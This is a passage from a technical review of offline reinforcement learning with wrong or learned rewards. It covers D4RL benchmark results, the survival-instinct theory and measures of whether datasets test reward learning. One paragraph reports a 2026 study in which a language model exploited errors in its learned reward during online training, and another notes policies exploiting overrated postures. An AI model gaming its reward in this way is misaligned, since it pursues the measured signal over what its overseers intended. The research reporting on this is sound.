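Zero rewards also did better than a reward network trained on the labelled transitions. On hopper with expert labelled data, the network led to scores of 67.6 with random unlabelled data and 51.7 with medium unlabelled data, compared with 78.6 and 64.4 for zero rewards in the same three-run experiment. In a medium-sized AntMaze, the scores were 0.0 for the network, 82.7 for zero rewards and 83.1 for the true reward. But the true AntMaze reward is zero everywhere except at the goal, so nearly all the zero labels there were correct.

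A reward network can overestimate a transition's reward, but a reward of zero can't be too high if zero is the lowest possible value. This argument applies equally to rewards learned from preferences, although Yu and colleagues trained their network on numerical rewards or success labels. Even so, on one Meta-World task, closing a door, the network led to a success rate of 99.3%, while zero rewards led to 12.3%. Averaged over four door and drawer tasks, zero rewards led to the higher success rate, 56.4% compared with 41.0%.

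### Tests from 2026

The two broad D4RL studies cover algorithms published between 2019 and 2022, but newer work still uses D4RL to test learned rewards. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) introduces a faster way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty. It reports that policies trained on its learned rewards performed competitively with policies trained on rewards from other methods. On a dataset where zero rewards do as well as true ones, similar policy performance can't show whether the learned rewards are as good as those from other methods.

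Wrong rewards have also done little harm in an experiment with language models. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) studies in-context reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by reading earlier attempts and their rewards. On all three benchmarks, random rewards and no rewards worked as well as true ones, within the variation between runs. Even with flipped rewards, the model did much better than when it sampled answers independently, though slightly worse than with true rewards on two programming benchmarks. As in the D4RL results, most of the improvement came from the recorded attempts rather than their rewards, although this experiment isn't a replication because it involves no offline training or pessimistic algorithm.

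## Why wrong rewards can still give good policies

A policy trained on a useless reward can still score well by copying good recordings. Copying explains most of the results on expert data, but some policies trained on wrong rewards did much better than both the recordings and a policy cloned from them. Li and colleagues attribute these results to a property of pessimistic algorithms combined with a property of many datasets.

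### Imitation

AWR gives each recorded action the weight e^{bA}, where A is the action's advantage. In their 2021 paper, Shin and colleagues work out what happens when every reward is zero:

1. Every recorded return is zero.
2. The value network learns to predict those returns, so it outputs zero in every state.
3. Every advantage (the return minus the estimated value) is therefore 0 − 0 = 0, and every weight is e⁰ = 1.
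4. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

which is the objective of behaviour cloning. The general solution in *Advantage-Weighted Regression* leads to the same result. The best policy is proportional to μ(a|s)e^{bA}, where μ(a|s) is how often the recordings take action a in state s, so with zero advantages it simply reproduces the recordings.

If an expert produced the data, copying it gives expert performance, so the reward adds nothing. Shin and colleagues explain their expert-data results this way, and Zhou and Biyik likewise say that offline algorithms largely ignore the reward when all the data comes from experts.

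A constant reward other than zero has the same effect only if all episodes last equally long. Suppose the reward is 1 at every step and γ is 0.99. An action followed by 20 more steps before a fall has a return of 18.2, while one followed by 100 steps has a return of 63.4. With b = 0.05, AWR gives the second action 9.6 times the weight of the first. If the reward is −1 instead, the first action gets 9.6 times the weight of the second. Shin and colleagues describe this as the ending of an episode leaking information about the task.

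The benchmark results fit this explanation. The average reward in the hopper data is positive, and AWR did better with the average reward than with zero reward on all five hopper datasets. On the expert data, for example, its return was 617.2 with the average reward and 427.6 with zero reward. On the five half-cheetah datasets, where every episode lasts 1,000 steps, the average reward did better on three and worse on two. Each figure comes from only three runs, so the individual differences are uncertain.

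Imitation can't explain the largest gains. The recordings in walker2d-medium-replay average a score of 14.8 and a length of 276 steps. Li and colleagues' cloned policy scored 19.3 and stayed up for 313 steps. ATAC, a pessimistic algorithm, scored 67.2 and stayed up for 968 steps when trained on the same data with all rewards set to zero. Something other than the reward must have caused it to select some of the recorded actions over others.

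### The survival instinct

Li and colleagues argue as follows:

1. A pessimistic algorithm favours policies that stay within the recorded data over the long term, whatever the reward. They call this the *survival instinct*.
2. In some datasets, the policies that stay within the data also do well on the true reward. They call this *positive data bias*.
3. On such a dataset, a pessimistic algorithm will therefore find a good policy even if the reward is wrong.

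The conclusion follows almost immediately from the premises, so the explanation depends on whether real algorithms and datasets satisfy them.

Pessimism can produce a survival instinct even when all the rewards are zero. Suppose that a certain lean takes the hopper, ten steps later, to a posture with no recorded continuation. A pessimistic algorithm gives that posture a low value. In the settings that Li and colleagues used for ATAC and PSPI, the lowest value allowed with zero rewards and γ = 0.99 is −200, which gives the lean a value of −181 after discounting over ten steps. A stride that the recordings continue indefinitely has a value of 0, so the policy avoids the lean. A cloned policy would lean as often as the recordings do, because cloning does not account for what happens later.

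In effect, the algorithm solves a constrained problem. If r̃ is the given reward, right or wrong, and μ is the distribution of recorded state-action pairs, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\ J_{\tilde r}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbf 1\{\mu(s_t,a_t)=0\}\Big]\le 0$$

The indicator is 1 whenever the policy takes an action that has no chance of appearing in the data. C(π) can't be negative, so the constraint allows only policies that never take such actions. The reward is used to rank those policies, and if it is zero everywhere, they all have the same return.

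Nothing in an algorithm such as ATAC mentions this constraint. The proof that it nevertheless applies starts from what pessimism is meant to achieve, which is a policy that performs well even if unrecorded actions turn out to be bad. Li and colleagues consider all the reward functions that match r̃ on the recorded actions and take any value between −R and 1 elsewhere. They call an algorithm *admissible* if, with enough data, its policy does nearly as well as any well-covered policy under every one of these functions. One of them is

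$$\tilde r(s,a)-\lambda\,\mathbf 1\{\mu(s,a)=0\}$$

which subtracts a large penalty λ from every unrecorded action. A policy that does nearly as well as possible under this function can't leave the data often, and it must also collect nearly as much of r̃ as the best policy that stays inside.

The penalty λ has to outweigh anything the policy could gain by leaving the data. In a task without randomness that lasts H steps, with rewards between −1 and 1, the total rewards of two policies differ by at most 2H, so λ = 2H + 1 is enough. An appendix to the paper uses 2H + 1 for all tasks of fixed length, but it can be too small when transitions are random. For 20 steps, λ is 41, so a policy that leaves the data for one step in one episode out of 1,000 has an expected penalty of 0.041, which a slightly higher reward would outweigh. The main theorem doesn't rely on λ = 2H + 1.

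Li and colleagues prove that ATAC, PSPI and several other algorithms are admissible, including some that learn a model of the environment. Their proofs assume finitely many states and actions and don't account for the difficulty of finding a policy that stays within the data. The theory therefore plausibly explains why neural networks controlling a robot can learn good policies from wrong rewards, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

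### Positive data bias

Whether survival is enough depends on how bad a surviving policy can be. Let Π_r̃(δ) be the set of policies that nearly solve the constrained problem, meaning that their return under r̃ is at most δ below the constrained optimum and C(π) is at most δ. A dataset is *1/ε-positively biased* for a class of rewards ℛ̃ if, for every δ ≥ 0,

$$\max_{\tilde r\in\tilde{\mathcal R}}\ \max_{\pi\in\Pi_{\tilde r}(\delta)}\big[J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)\big]\ \le\ \epsilon+O(\delta)$$

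Here J is the return under the true reward and π* is the best policy. Suppose π* has a return of 100 and the policies that stay within the data's support have returns of 98, 95 and 60. Under a zero reward, all three solve the constrained problem equally well. Since ε is defined using the worst of them, it is 100 − 60 = 40. If the data didn't support the third policy, ε would be 5.

No reward is harder than zero by this definition, because a zero reward rules out none of the surviving policies. A dataset biased enough for zero rewards is therefore biased enough for negated ones too. In practice, negated rewards often do more harm, because an algorithm trained on zero rewards may happen to pick a good surviving policy, while one trained on negated rewards favors bad policies. On walker2d-medium-replay, for example, ATAC scored 67.2 with zero rewards and 42.3 with negated ones.

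The theorem combines the two premises. It assumes that the data cover the best policy, that the dataset is 1/ε-positively biased and that the algorithm is pessimistic enough. Under some further technical conditions, the learned policy π̂ then satisfies, with high probability,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \epsilon+O(\iota)$$

for every reward in ℛ̃. The number ι shrinks as the dataset grows and the algorithm becomes more pessimistic. It also limits the probability that the policy leaves the data, with later departures counting for less.

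Recordings of the best policy have ε = 0, since the only way to stay within them is to do what the best policy does. Data that is only good on average can still be good for imitation, but a policy trained on it with a wrong reward can do worse than a cloned one. If an expert driver brakes needlessly 1% of the time, a cloned policy would do so about as often and otherwise drive well. A pessimistic algorithm with a wrong reward might brake constantly, because the data include both braking and driving.

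### A grid with a key and lava

Li and colleagues illustrate the argument with a small grid in which an agent can turn left, turn right or move forward at each of 20 steps. The true reward is 1 for reaching a key, −1 for touching lava and −0.01 for other steps, and the agent can stay at the key without penalty. The dataset contains 400 identical episodes in which the agent touches the lava and 100 identical episodes in which it takes the best route to the key. Recording stops when the agent touches lava, while the successful episodes run for all 20 steps.

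Behaviour cloning picks the most common action in each state, so it heads for the lava and gets a return of −1.19. The pessimistic algorithm PEVI achieves the best possible return, 0.92, whether it is trained on the true reward or on zero, random or negated rewards.

PEVI works backwards from the last step and gives a very low value to anything missing from the data. No recorded action follows contact with the lava, so the lava state keeps this low value. The table shows the effect when this value is −25 and the agent touches the lava on its fourth step. Random rewards average 0.5 per step.

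| Reward | Value of the path to the key | Value of the path to the lava |
|---|---:|---:|
| True | 0.92 | −26.03 |
| Zero | 0 | −25 |
| Random | about 10 | about −23 |
| Negated | −0.92 | −23.97 |

The path to the key has the higher value in every case. If unrecorded situations had a value of 0 instead, the two paths would tie under zero rewards, and the lava path would have the higher value under negated rewards, 1.03 to −0.92. The result depends just as much on how the data was recorded. If the failed episodes had also continued for 20 steps, walking through lava would have been another way to stay within the data, and a zero reward couldn't have ruled it out.

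The low value of unrecorded situations leads the agent to the key. PEVI also subtracts a penalty of β/√n from the value of an action recorded n times. This penalty is 0.05β for an action recorded 400 times and 0.1β for one recorded 100 times, so on its own it would favour the lava. Li and colleagues note in their appendix that the penalty isn't needed here, because the grid has no randomness.

### Length bias in the robot datasets

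The grid data has a *length bias*, meaning that the longer episodes are also the better ones. Li and colleagues found this bias in most of the hopper and walker2d datasets, where a fall ends the episode. In hopper-medium, an episode's score is almost proportional to its length. The bias is weaker in the medium-replay datasets, which contain more varied behaviour, and absent from half-cheetah, where every episode lasts 1,000 steps.

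They prove that a dataset has this bias if recording stops whenever the reward falls well below its maximum, or if the data contain no action after which even the best policy would lose much of its future return. They say the hopper and walker2d datasets, except medium-replay, meet these conditions.

Length bias seems too generous an explanation for the weaker datasets, because it accounts for the robots staying upright better than for their moving fast. A hopper that stands still earns about 1 per step, while the D4RL expert earns about 3.2. When the data let a policy stand still indefinitely, survival guarantees less than a third of the expert's return, which is roughly what ATAC achieved on hopper-random with negated rewards. The theorem also assumes that the data cover the best policy, which is doubtful when they were recorded from an untrained or half-trained policy.

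Li and colleagues report that the surviving trajectories in the medium-expert data for half-cheetah range in score from 0 to nearly 100. A policy can therefore stay within the data and still perform poorly, which is why negated rewards could steer four of the five algorithms to the slower way of running.

Length bias is different in goal-reaching tasks because a good policy finishes early. Li and colleagues marked success as terminal in their Meta-World data, so in theory reaching the goal counts as surviving forever, while the data for a failed attempt ends after 500 steps.

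Pessimism has to be strong for this to work with negated rewards, which are never below zero here. With a discount factor of 0.998, a failed attempt that earns 1 per step collects 316 over 500 steps. If the algorithm then gives the cut-off state a value of −1,000, the lowest the settings allow, that adds −367 after discounting, and the total is −51. Success still looks better, but not by much. A jammed robot arm could also undermine the bias, because its state at the cut-off may look the same as it did 100 steps earlier. A policy could then keep the arm jammed without ever going outside the data.

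### Robustness without explicit pessimism

The proof doesn't cover implicit Q-learning (IQL), the usual choice in preference research. IQL has no explicit penalty for leaving the data, but Li and colleagues suggest that it can sometimes be pessimistic enough anyway.

With zero rewards, IQL trains Q(s,a) towards γV(s′), and V(s) always lies between the lowest and highest Q-values of the actions recorded in s. Each update shrinks the values by the factor γ, so the only stable solution is zero everywhere. All the advantages are then zero, and IQL becomes behaviour cloning, as AWR does.

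With zero rewards, IQL scored within six points of behavior cloning on 12 of the 15 D4RL locomotion datasets and 10 to 44 points lower on the other three. It never beat cloning by more than 3.2 points. A good zero-reward score from IQL is therefore evidence that the recorded behavior is worth copying, not that the algorithm has a survival instinct.

Good results with negated rewards are harder to explain, because these rewards do rank the recorded actions. On hopper-medium-expert, IQL scored 94.5 with negated rewards, while behaviour cloning scored 53.6. The IQL hopper stayed up for 883 steps on average, compared with 542 for the cloned one. Perhaps the slower strides that the negated reward favours are also steadier, but Li and colleagues didn't test this.

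### Falls in the data

Another objection is that some wrong rewards favour survival directly. The random rewards average 0.5 per step. If a fall ends the episode and γ = 0.99, staying up forever is worth 50, while falling after 20 steps is worth 9.1, so even an algorithm with no pessimism would learn to stay up. Negated rewards favour falling. At −3 per step, staying up forever is worth −300, while falling after 20 steps is worth about −55.

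Li and colleagues avoided both effects by deleting the recorded falls. Without them, nothing in the data shows that a fall stops the rewards, so random rewards no longer favor staying up and negated rewards no longer favor falling.

Deleting the falls makes the evidence for a survival instinct clearer, especially with zero rewards, which favour neither falling nor staying upright. With the true reward, ATAC and PSPI did about as well on most datasets without the falls as with them, so the deletion alone doesn't explain their scores. But Li and colleagues didn't train any policies on wrong rewards with the falls left in, so their results don't show that a pessimistic algorithm would learn to stay upright under a negated reward that favours falling.

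Studies of preference-based RL usually end an episode when the robot falls. If min-max rescaling makes the learned reward non-negative, that reward favours staying upright because longer episodes accumulate more of it, even if the network has learned nothing from the labels. A good hopper score may therefore come partly from the rescaling, and this effect doesn't depend on a survival instinct.

### When the data favour the wrong behaviour

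A survival instinct helps only when the behaviour it preserves is desirable. Suppose a drone's recorder switches off when the drone lands, and nothing in the file marks the landing as a success. Every landing then leads out of the data, while hovering can continue indefinitely within it. A pessimistic algorithm may keep the drone in the air even if the reward for landing is correct, because the low value it assigns to what follows outweighs that reward.

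Li and colleagues warn that the right reward may not produce the right behaviour on data like this. They also warn that if past decisions in a dataset treat one group of people worse than another, changing the rewards may not correct the policy, because the fairer decisions may be missing from the data. In preference-based learning, this limits how much a judge can change the policy by labelling recorded segments.

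### Robustness to errors in a learned reward

Li and colleagues call offline reinforcement learning *doubly robust*: given enough coverage, it can find a good policy if either the reward is correct or the dataset is positively biased. A reward learned from preferences usually falls somewhere between correct and useless, and one of their results covers this case. Suppose that on the recorded actions the learned reward differs by at most ε₁ from the true reward, or from a version of it changed only by potential shaping. The policy's shortfall is then at most about

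$$\frac{2\epsilon_1}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.99 and true rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100. An error of 0.01 per step lowers the return by at most about 2, and an error of 0.1 by at most about 20. Errors on unrecorded actions don't affect the main term, because a sufficiently pessimistic policy rarely takes those actions. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't matter, but only because this theory assumes episodes never end.

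The bound applies to any dataset that covers the best policy, even when survival alone would not be enough. It also shows that a reward network needs to be accurate on everything in the recordings, including rare behaviour such as the hopper's deep crouch.

### Safety from filtered data

If the data contain only safe states, and some policy can stay within them, a survival instinct should keep the learned policy safe. Li and colleagues tested this on 16 datasets from SafetyGymnasium, a benchmark in which simulated robots incur costs for unsafe behaviour. They deleted every transition with a cost and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest. They compared these with the best specialised safe-learning algorithm for each task in the benchmark's published results. Those algorithms had the full data, and many also received a target for the total cost.

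ATAC stayed within the cost limit on 9 of the 16 tasks, compared with 7 for the best specialised algorithm and 6 for PSPI. But ATAC earned less reward than the specialised algorithm on 11 tasks. The results are averages over only three runs, and Li and colleagues call them preliminary.

The method failed on the four circle tasks, where ATAC and PSPI had costs between 2.4 and 6.0 times the limit. Li and colleagues suspect that safe behaviour is hard to learn from these datasets, because other algorithms also struggled. That can't be the whole explanation, since a specialised algorithm kept its cost to 0.69 times the limit on one of the four tasks. Deleting the unsafe transitions may have left no complete safe route in the data, in which case the theory offers no guarantee.

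The protection that pessimism provides may also not last if the agent later continues learning by acting. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model trained offline on preferences, then online with a learned reward. The more conservative the offline training was, the more the model later exploited errors in that reward, contrary to what offline theory would suggest. The setting differs from robot control, and the result doesn't apply to a policy that stops learning after the offline stage.

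### Why broader data makes the reward matter more

Researchers often try to collect data that is as varied as possible, because more coverage allows better policies. But varied data also adds more ways to survive, including bad ones, so the policy depends more on the reward to choose among them. Results on the hopper task show both effects. With the true reward, ATAC scored higher on the varied medium-replay data than on the medium data, but with zero rewards it scored 28 points lower on medium-replay than on medium. Someone with an unreliable reward would have done better with the narrower medium data.

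The pattern is less regular on walker2d. With zero reward in place of the true reward, ATAC's score fell by 10 points on the medium data and 19 on medium-replay, as the theory predicts, but PSPI's fell by about 16 points on both. With negated rewards, PSPI's score fell by 10 points on the medium data and 29 on medium-replay. More varied data therefore doesn't always make an uninformative reward more harmful, although it increases the number of bad policies an algorithm could learn from a misleading one.

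The effect of varied data is clearest in the mazes. A ball can roll almost anywhere and still stay within the data, so staying within the data does not by itself direct the ball toward the goal.

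## How to tell whether a benchmark measures reward learning

Researchers in preference learning usually judge a learned reward by the policy it produces. If the policy scores about as well as one trained on the true reward, they conclude that the network learned the reward well. That conclusion is justified only if a bad reward would have led to a much lower score. This is true in the mazes but not on much of the hopper data, so researchers have to check it for each dataset.

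Shin and colleagues published the numbers needed for such a check. On halfcheetah-medium, their method OPRL scored 103.0, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100. A policy trained on a constant reward scored 97.5, so OPRL's high score is weak evidence that it learned the reward. On hopper-expert, the constant reward led to a higher score than OPRL, 108.2 compared with 93.2.

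### Measuring whether a dataset needs a reward

Shin and colleagues turn this comparison into a *degradation percentage*. Let G be the return of a policy trained on the true reward. Let b₁, b₂ and b₃ be the returns from training on a constant reward, training on zero reward and acting at random. Then

$$\text{degradation}=100\times\frac{\max\big(G-\max_i b_i,\ 0\big)}{G-\min_i b_i}$$

In the flow-merge traffic task, G is 160.3 and the three baselines are 85.2, 85.6 and 117.0. The best baseline falls 43.3 short of G and the worst falls 75.1 short, so the degradation is 43.3/75.1, or 57.7%. The degradation is 86% and 87% in the two mazes. Shin and colleagues kept the datasets with degradation above 20%, so that OPRL had enough room to improve on an uninformative reward.

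The other two datasets the paper kept are weaker choices. The published returns for halfcheetah-random give a degradation of 19.98%, just under the threshold, and even training on the true reward produces a robot that barely moves. The published degradation for kitchen-complete is 25%, but the paper rounds the returns too heavily for readers to check it. The 16.7% for kitchen-mixed must be wrong, because a constant reward did better than the true reward, which makes the degradation zero.

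The percentage also depends on the algorithm. On halfcheetah-medium-replay it is 4.6% for AWR, the algorithm that Shin and colleagues used to select datasets, but 73% for CQL. So a dataset that can't test reward learning with one algorithm may be a good test with another.

Li and colleagues instead measure how well a policy does under the worst of several wrong rewards. They train on zero, random and negated rewards, take the lowest of the three returns, and compare it with an estimate Ĵ* of the best possible return:

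$$\text{estimated positive bias}=\frac{\hat J^{*}}{\max\{\hat J^{*}-\min(J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{random}},J_{\text{negated}}),\ 0\}}$$

The bias is 2 if the worst wrong reward still gives half of the best possible return, 10 if it gives 90%, and infinite if it gives all of it. If Ĵ* is the D4RL expert's score of 100, the bias under ATAC is 11.8 for hopper-medium and 1.9 for hopper-medium-replay.

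The two measures can give conflicting results for the same dataset. The table shows both measures, calculated from Li and colleagues' scores on halfcheetah-medium-expert. Zero and random rewards count as uninformative, and a random policy scores 0.

| | CQL | CQL, deeper networks | ATAC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True reward | 75.2 | 88.0 | 91.5 |
| Zero reward | 81.2 | 75.5 | 46.4 |
| Random reward | 69.6 | 80.0 | 44.9 |
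| Negated reward | 42.4 | 42.6 | 41.0 |
| Degradation | 0% | 9% | 49% |
| Estimated positive bias | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The standard version of CQL did better with zero rewards than with true ones, so the degradation is 0% and a reward seems unnecessary on this dataset. Yet the estimated bias is low, because a negated reward makes CQL perform much worse by steering the policy to the slower of two recorded ways of running. Adding a layer to CQL's networks and changing its policy slightly raised the degradation from 0% to 9%.

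Degradation is usually the more useful measure for preference learning, because a network fitted to mostly correct labels is far more likely to learn too little about the reward than to learn it backwards. The first thing to rule out is therefore that an uninformative reward would score just as well. A high positive bias also disqualifies a dataset, because if even the worst wrong reward gives nearly the best possible return, an uninformative one must too. The CQL results show that a dataset with low bias can still be unsuitable.

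The uninformative baseline needs the same processing as the learned reward. If a pipeline rescales rewards to between 0 and 1 and the hopper data include falls, the fair baseline is a positive constant, which favours staying upright, rather than zero. Even a constant only approximates a failed reward network, whose output still varies smoothly with the robot's posture, so a network trained on shuffled labels would be a closer match.

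Li and colleagues recommend training with wrong rewards alongside the true one whenever researchers evaluate an offline algorithm, because a high score may come from the data and the algorithm's pessimism rather than the reward. The extra runs take a modest amount of compute. One of their training runs took about 5.5 hours on a cloud machine, so six zero-reward runs would take about 33 hours per dataset. Other researchers using the same algorithm and settings can reuse the results, because zero-reward runs don't depend on any labels.

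### Tasks that the recordings weren't made for

A benchmark can also make the reward matter by requiring behaviour that the data don't favour. Shin and colleagues added a forbidden region to the middle of the medium maze. After 25 comparisons, chosen by ensemble disagreement, the policy took a longer route around the region to the goal. In an open maze, where the recordings show a ball travelling between random points on a 5-by-3 grid, they trained separate policies to circle in each direction, trace a 2, trace a Z and stay near the top.

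These tasks have a built-in control because the recordings stay the same and only the preferences change. Imitation and pessimism therefore can't explain why one policy circles clockwise and another anticlockwise. However, the evidence is mostly visual. The paper shows sample trajectories for the mazes but gives no success rates for the forbidden region or the shapes.

In the experiment with a pole on a cart, Shin and colleagues counted the steps, out of 200, on which each behaviour occurred while the cart was in view. They counted the pole as balanced if it was within 24 degrees of upright.

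| Preferred behaviour | Steps in the recordings | Steps with the trained policy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Balancing the pole | 23 | 111 |
| Spinning it clockwise | 71 | 128 |
| Spinning it anticlockwise | 72 | 190 |

The anticlockwise result is the most convincing. The clockwise result is weaker than it looks, because the count depends only on which way the pole is moving at each step. A pole that swung back and forth would move clockwise on about 100 of the 200 steps. The table also compares each policy with the recordings, not with a policy trained on zero reward, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the labels.

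### Recordings on which wrong rewards fail

Choi and colleagues built larger datasets for the same purpose, with tasks from Meta-World and the DeepMind Control Suite. They point out that earlier datasets designed for this problem had been tested with 100 comparisons or fewer, while their own tests use 500, 1,000 or more.

The *medium-replay* datasets contain all the experience from three training runs of soft actor-critic, an online algorithm, on the true reward. Training stopped when the algorithm succeeded about half the time. Success was checked only every 50,000 steps, so the final rate ranged from 32% for sweeping an object to 78% for pulling a lever. The data therefore include everything from clumsy first movements to fairly competent attempts.

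The *medium-expert* datasets mix 600 trajectories for each task. An expert controller produced 50 for the task itself, 50 for the same task with objects and goals in different positions, and 100 for a different task. Another 200 come from random actions, and the last 200 come from a controller that picked an expert or a random action with equal probability at each step. Choi and colleagues also added random noise to every controller's actions.

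They then trained IQL on each dataset with the true reward and with Li and colleagues' three wrong rewards. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over six runs.

| Task | True | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| *Medium-replay* | | | | |
| Press a button from above | 88.3 | 12.1 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| The same, behind a wall | 56.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Close a box | 93.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
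| Turn a dial | 75.4 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 2.4 |
| Sweep an object | 98.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 78.8 | 24.7 | 23.4 | 0.1 |
| Open a drawer | 100.0 | 25.7 | 22.3 | 0.0 |
| Pull a lever | 98.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| *Medium-expert* | | | | |
| Close a box | 65.0 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Sweep an object | 85.3 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Hammer a nail | 65.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

IQL averaged 86% success on the eight medium-replay tasks with the true reward and 10% with zero reward. On Li and colleagues' Meta-World recordings, which came from a scripted expert with and without noise, it averaged 69% with the true reward and 70% with zero reward. Both results are for "Meta-World", so readers can't tell from a benchmark's name whether a score depends on the reward; the recordings and the way episodes end matter more.

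The Control Suite datasets also pass this test, but less clearly. In a walking task, training on the true reward gave a return of 840 and training on random rewards gave 234. For a simulated humanoid, the returns were 251 and 65. Random rewards still produced about a quarter of the true reward's return, so a learned reward has to improve on that.

### How much of the gap a learned reward recovers

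A success rate of 25% means very different things for closing a box and for sweeping an object into a hole, because uninformative rewards already give 25% on the second task. A simple correction is to measure how far a learned reward moves the score from the best wrong-reward score, W, towards the true-reward score, G. For a method with score S, the share of the gap it recovers is

$$\frac{S-W}{G-W}$$

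With 500 comparisons, the usual MR pipeline closes the box 10.3% of the time, so its share is (10.3 − 0.5)/(93.4 − 0.5), or about 11%. LiRE, which uses the same number of comparisons but arranges the segments in ranked lists, closes it 51.5% of the time, for a share of 55%. The table gives this share for all eight medium-replay tasks.

| Task | MR success rate | MR share of the gap | LiRE success rate | LiRE share of the gap |
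|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Press a button from above | 9.6 | −5% | 67.2 | 72% |
| The same, behind a wall | 0.1 | −3% | 79.1 | 142% |
| Close a box | 10.3 | 11% | 51.5 | 55% |
| Turn a dial | 50.2 | 58% | 79.1 | 106% |
| Sweep an object | 79.8 | 81% | 77.5 | 79% |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 24.8 | 0% | 49.1 | 45% |
| Open a drawer | 98.1 | 97% | 99.4 | 99% |
| Pull a lever | 50.5 | 51% | 95.7 | 97% |

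On three tasks, MR's learned reward had no measurable benefit. On the first button task, MR scored 9.6, against 12.1 for zero reward and 13.0 for random rewards. On sweeping into a hole, it scored 24.8, against 24.7 for zero reward. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs, so the negative shares don't mean that the learned reward was harmful, and a small benefit could also have gone undetected.

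At the other extreme, MR recovers 97% of the gap on the drawer-opening task, so the dataset tests reward learning but can't distinguish between good methods. It can still be used to identify a method that fails, such as IPL, which scored 19.0, below the 25.7 that IQL reaches with zero reward.

The shares above 100% show that the true-reward score isn't a ceiling. With the true reward, IQL pressed the button behind the wall only 56% of the time, and LiRE's learned reward raised this to 79%. As with CQL on the Adroit tasks, the learned reward probably suits the algorithm better. On such tasks, the share measures how useful the reward was to IQL, not how accurately it matched the true reward.

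The correction also matters in the Control Suite. LiRE's return on the walking humanoid was 104, which is 41% of the 251 achieved with the true reward but only 21% of the gap. On the easier walker, LiRE recovered 97%.

Researchers can also inspect the reward directly. Choi and colleagues plotted the learned total reward of box-closing segments against the true total and found a stronger correlation for LiRE than for MR. But the plot uses the networks' training segments, so it doesn't show how well the rewards generalise. Accuracy on unseen pairs would be a better test. Neither check replaces the policy score, because a reward can rank most segments correctly and still overrate one posture that the policy then exploits.

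### How the ranking of methods changes

The methods that did well on D4RL did much worse on these data. The table gives average success rates over the eight medium-replay tasks. SeqRank compares each new segment with the one before it, which produces short ranked lists of two or three groups.

| Method | 500 comparisons | 1,000 comparisons | Tasks on which it beat MR, with 500 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
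| LiRE | 74.8 | 82.9 | 7 |
| SeqRank | 50.3 | 54.0 | 8 |
| OPRL | 42.5 | 43.0 | 6 |
| Preference Transformer | 40.9 | 38.7 | 4 |
| MR | 40.4 | 43.8 | – |
| IPL | 23.8 | 29.9 | 3 |
| DPPO | 15.2 | 15.8 | 1 |

IQL averages 86.1 with the true reward and 10.4 with either zero or random rewards, whichever scores higher on each task. DPPO scores less than five points above that 10.4 baseline. On D4RL locomotion with human labels, An and colleagues had found that DPPO beat the Preference Transformer by 11 points. IPL had matched the Preference Transformer on those tasks but trails it by 17 points here.

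The Preference Transformer did much better than MR at turning the dial and pulling the lever but much worse at sweeping, so the two performed about equally overall. OPRL's wins over MR were mostly small. Choi and colleagues conclude that existing methods are rarely better than MR on data that need a reward. That is fair for DPPO and IPL but too harsh on SeqRank, which beat MR on every task.

The ranking of methods also depends on how the data were made. On the medium-expert version of the box task, DPPO did best, with 41.0% against 25.3% for LiRE and 15.3% for MR. On the hammer task, LiRE reached 50.2% and no other method exceeded 8%. Eight tasks with data recorded in one way are therefore a narrow basis for ranking methods.

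The experimental setup may also have affected the ranking. A program computed all the preference labels without errors, so the results show which methods learn best from consistent labels. All the methods with a separate reward model used IQL, with settings carried over from D4RL's locomotion tasks. Those settings can't be badly wrong, since IQL does well with them when trained on the true reward, but they may suit some learned rewards better than others. IPL and DPPO used settings from their published code, which covered locomotion and other Meta-World data.

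The length of reward training matters even more. When Choi and colleagues made 5,000 passes over the labels instead of 300, MR's share of the gap, averaged over the eight tasks, rose from 36% to 59%. They tested longer training only for MR and LiRE, so the other methods might have gained as well.

At least one entry in the comparison is also uncertain, because the main results give OPRL a 54.7% success rate at pulling the lever, while an appendix gives 96.0% for what appears to be the same setting. OPRL's share of the gap on that task is either 55% or 97%, depending on which figure is correct.

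### Evaluation in 2025 and 2026

Kang and Oh later tested APPO, which trains a policy against a pessimistic model, on Choi and colleagues' recordings because policies trained on them with wrong rewards perform poorly. With 500 scripted labels per task, they ran APPO and MR five times each and took the other methods' scores from Choi and colleagues.

| Task | MR, 500 labels | APPO, 500 labels | MR, 1,000 labels | APPO, 1,000 labels |
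|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Press a button from above | 10.1 | 53.5 | 8.5 | 59.0 |
| The same, behind a wall | 0.3 | 64.3 | 0.5 | 63.0 |
| Close a box | 29.1 | 18.2 | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| Turn a dial | 61.4 | 81.0 | 69.4 | 81.4 |
| Sweep an object | 87.0 | 26.8 | 87.5 | 17.4 |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 28.4 | 24.1 | 26.0 | 18.2 |
| Open a drawer | 98.0 | 87.7 | 98.4 | 98.6 |
| Pull a lever | 79.3 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 77.0 |

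Kang and Oh summarise the 16 comparisons by average rank, which is 2.13 for APPO and 2.31 for MR. They describe APPO as comparable to the best existing methods, but they do not compare it with LiRE or SeqRank, which both had published scores on the same data.

Their MR scores show why small differences are hard to trust. MR closed the box 29.1% of the time in their runs and 10.3% in Choi and colleagues', and its averages over the eight tasks were 49.2% and 40.4%. The two averages differ by almost nine points for the same baseline, which is more than APPO's lead of under five points over MR with 500 labels.

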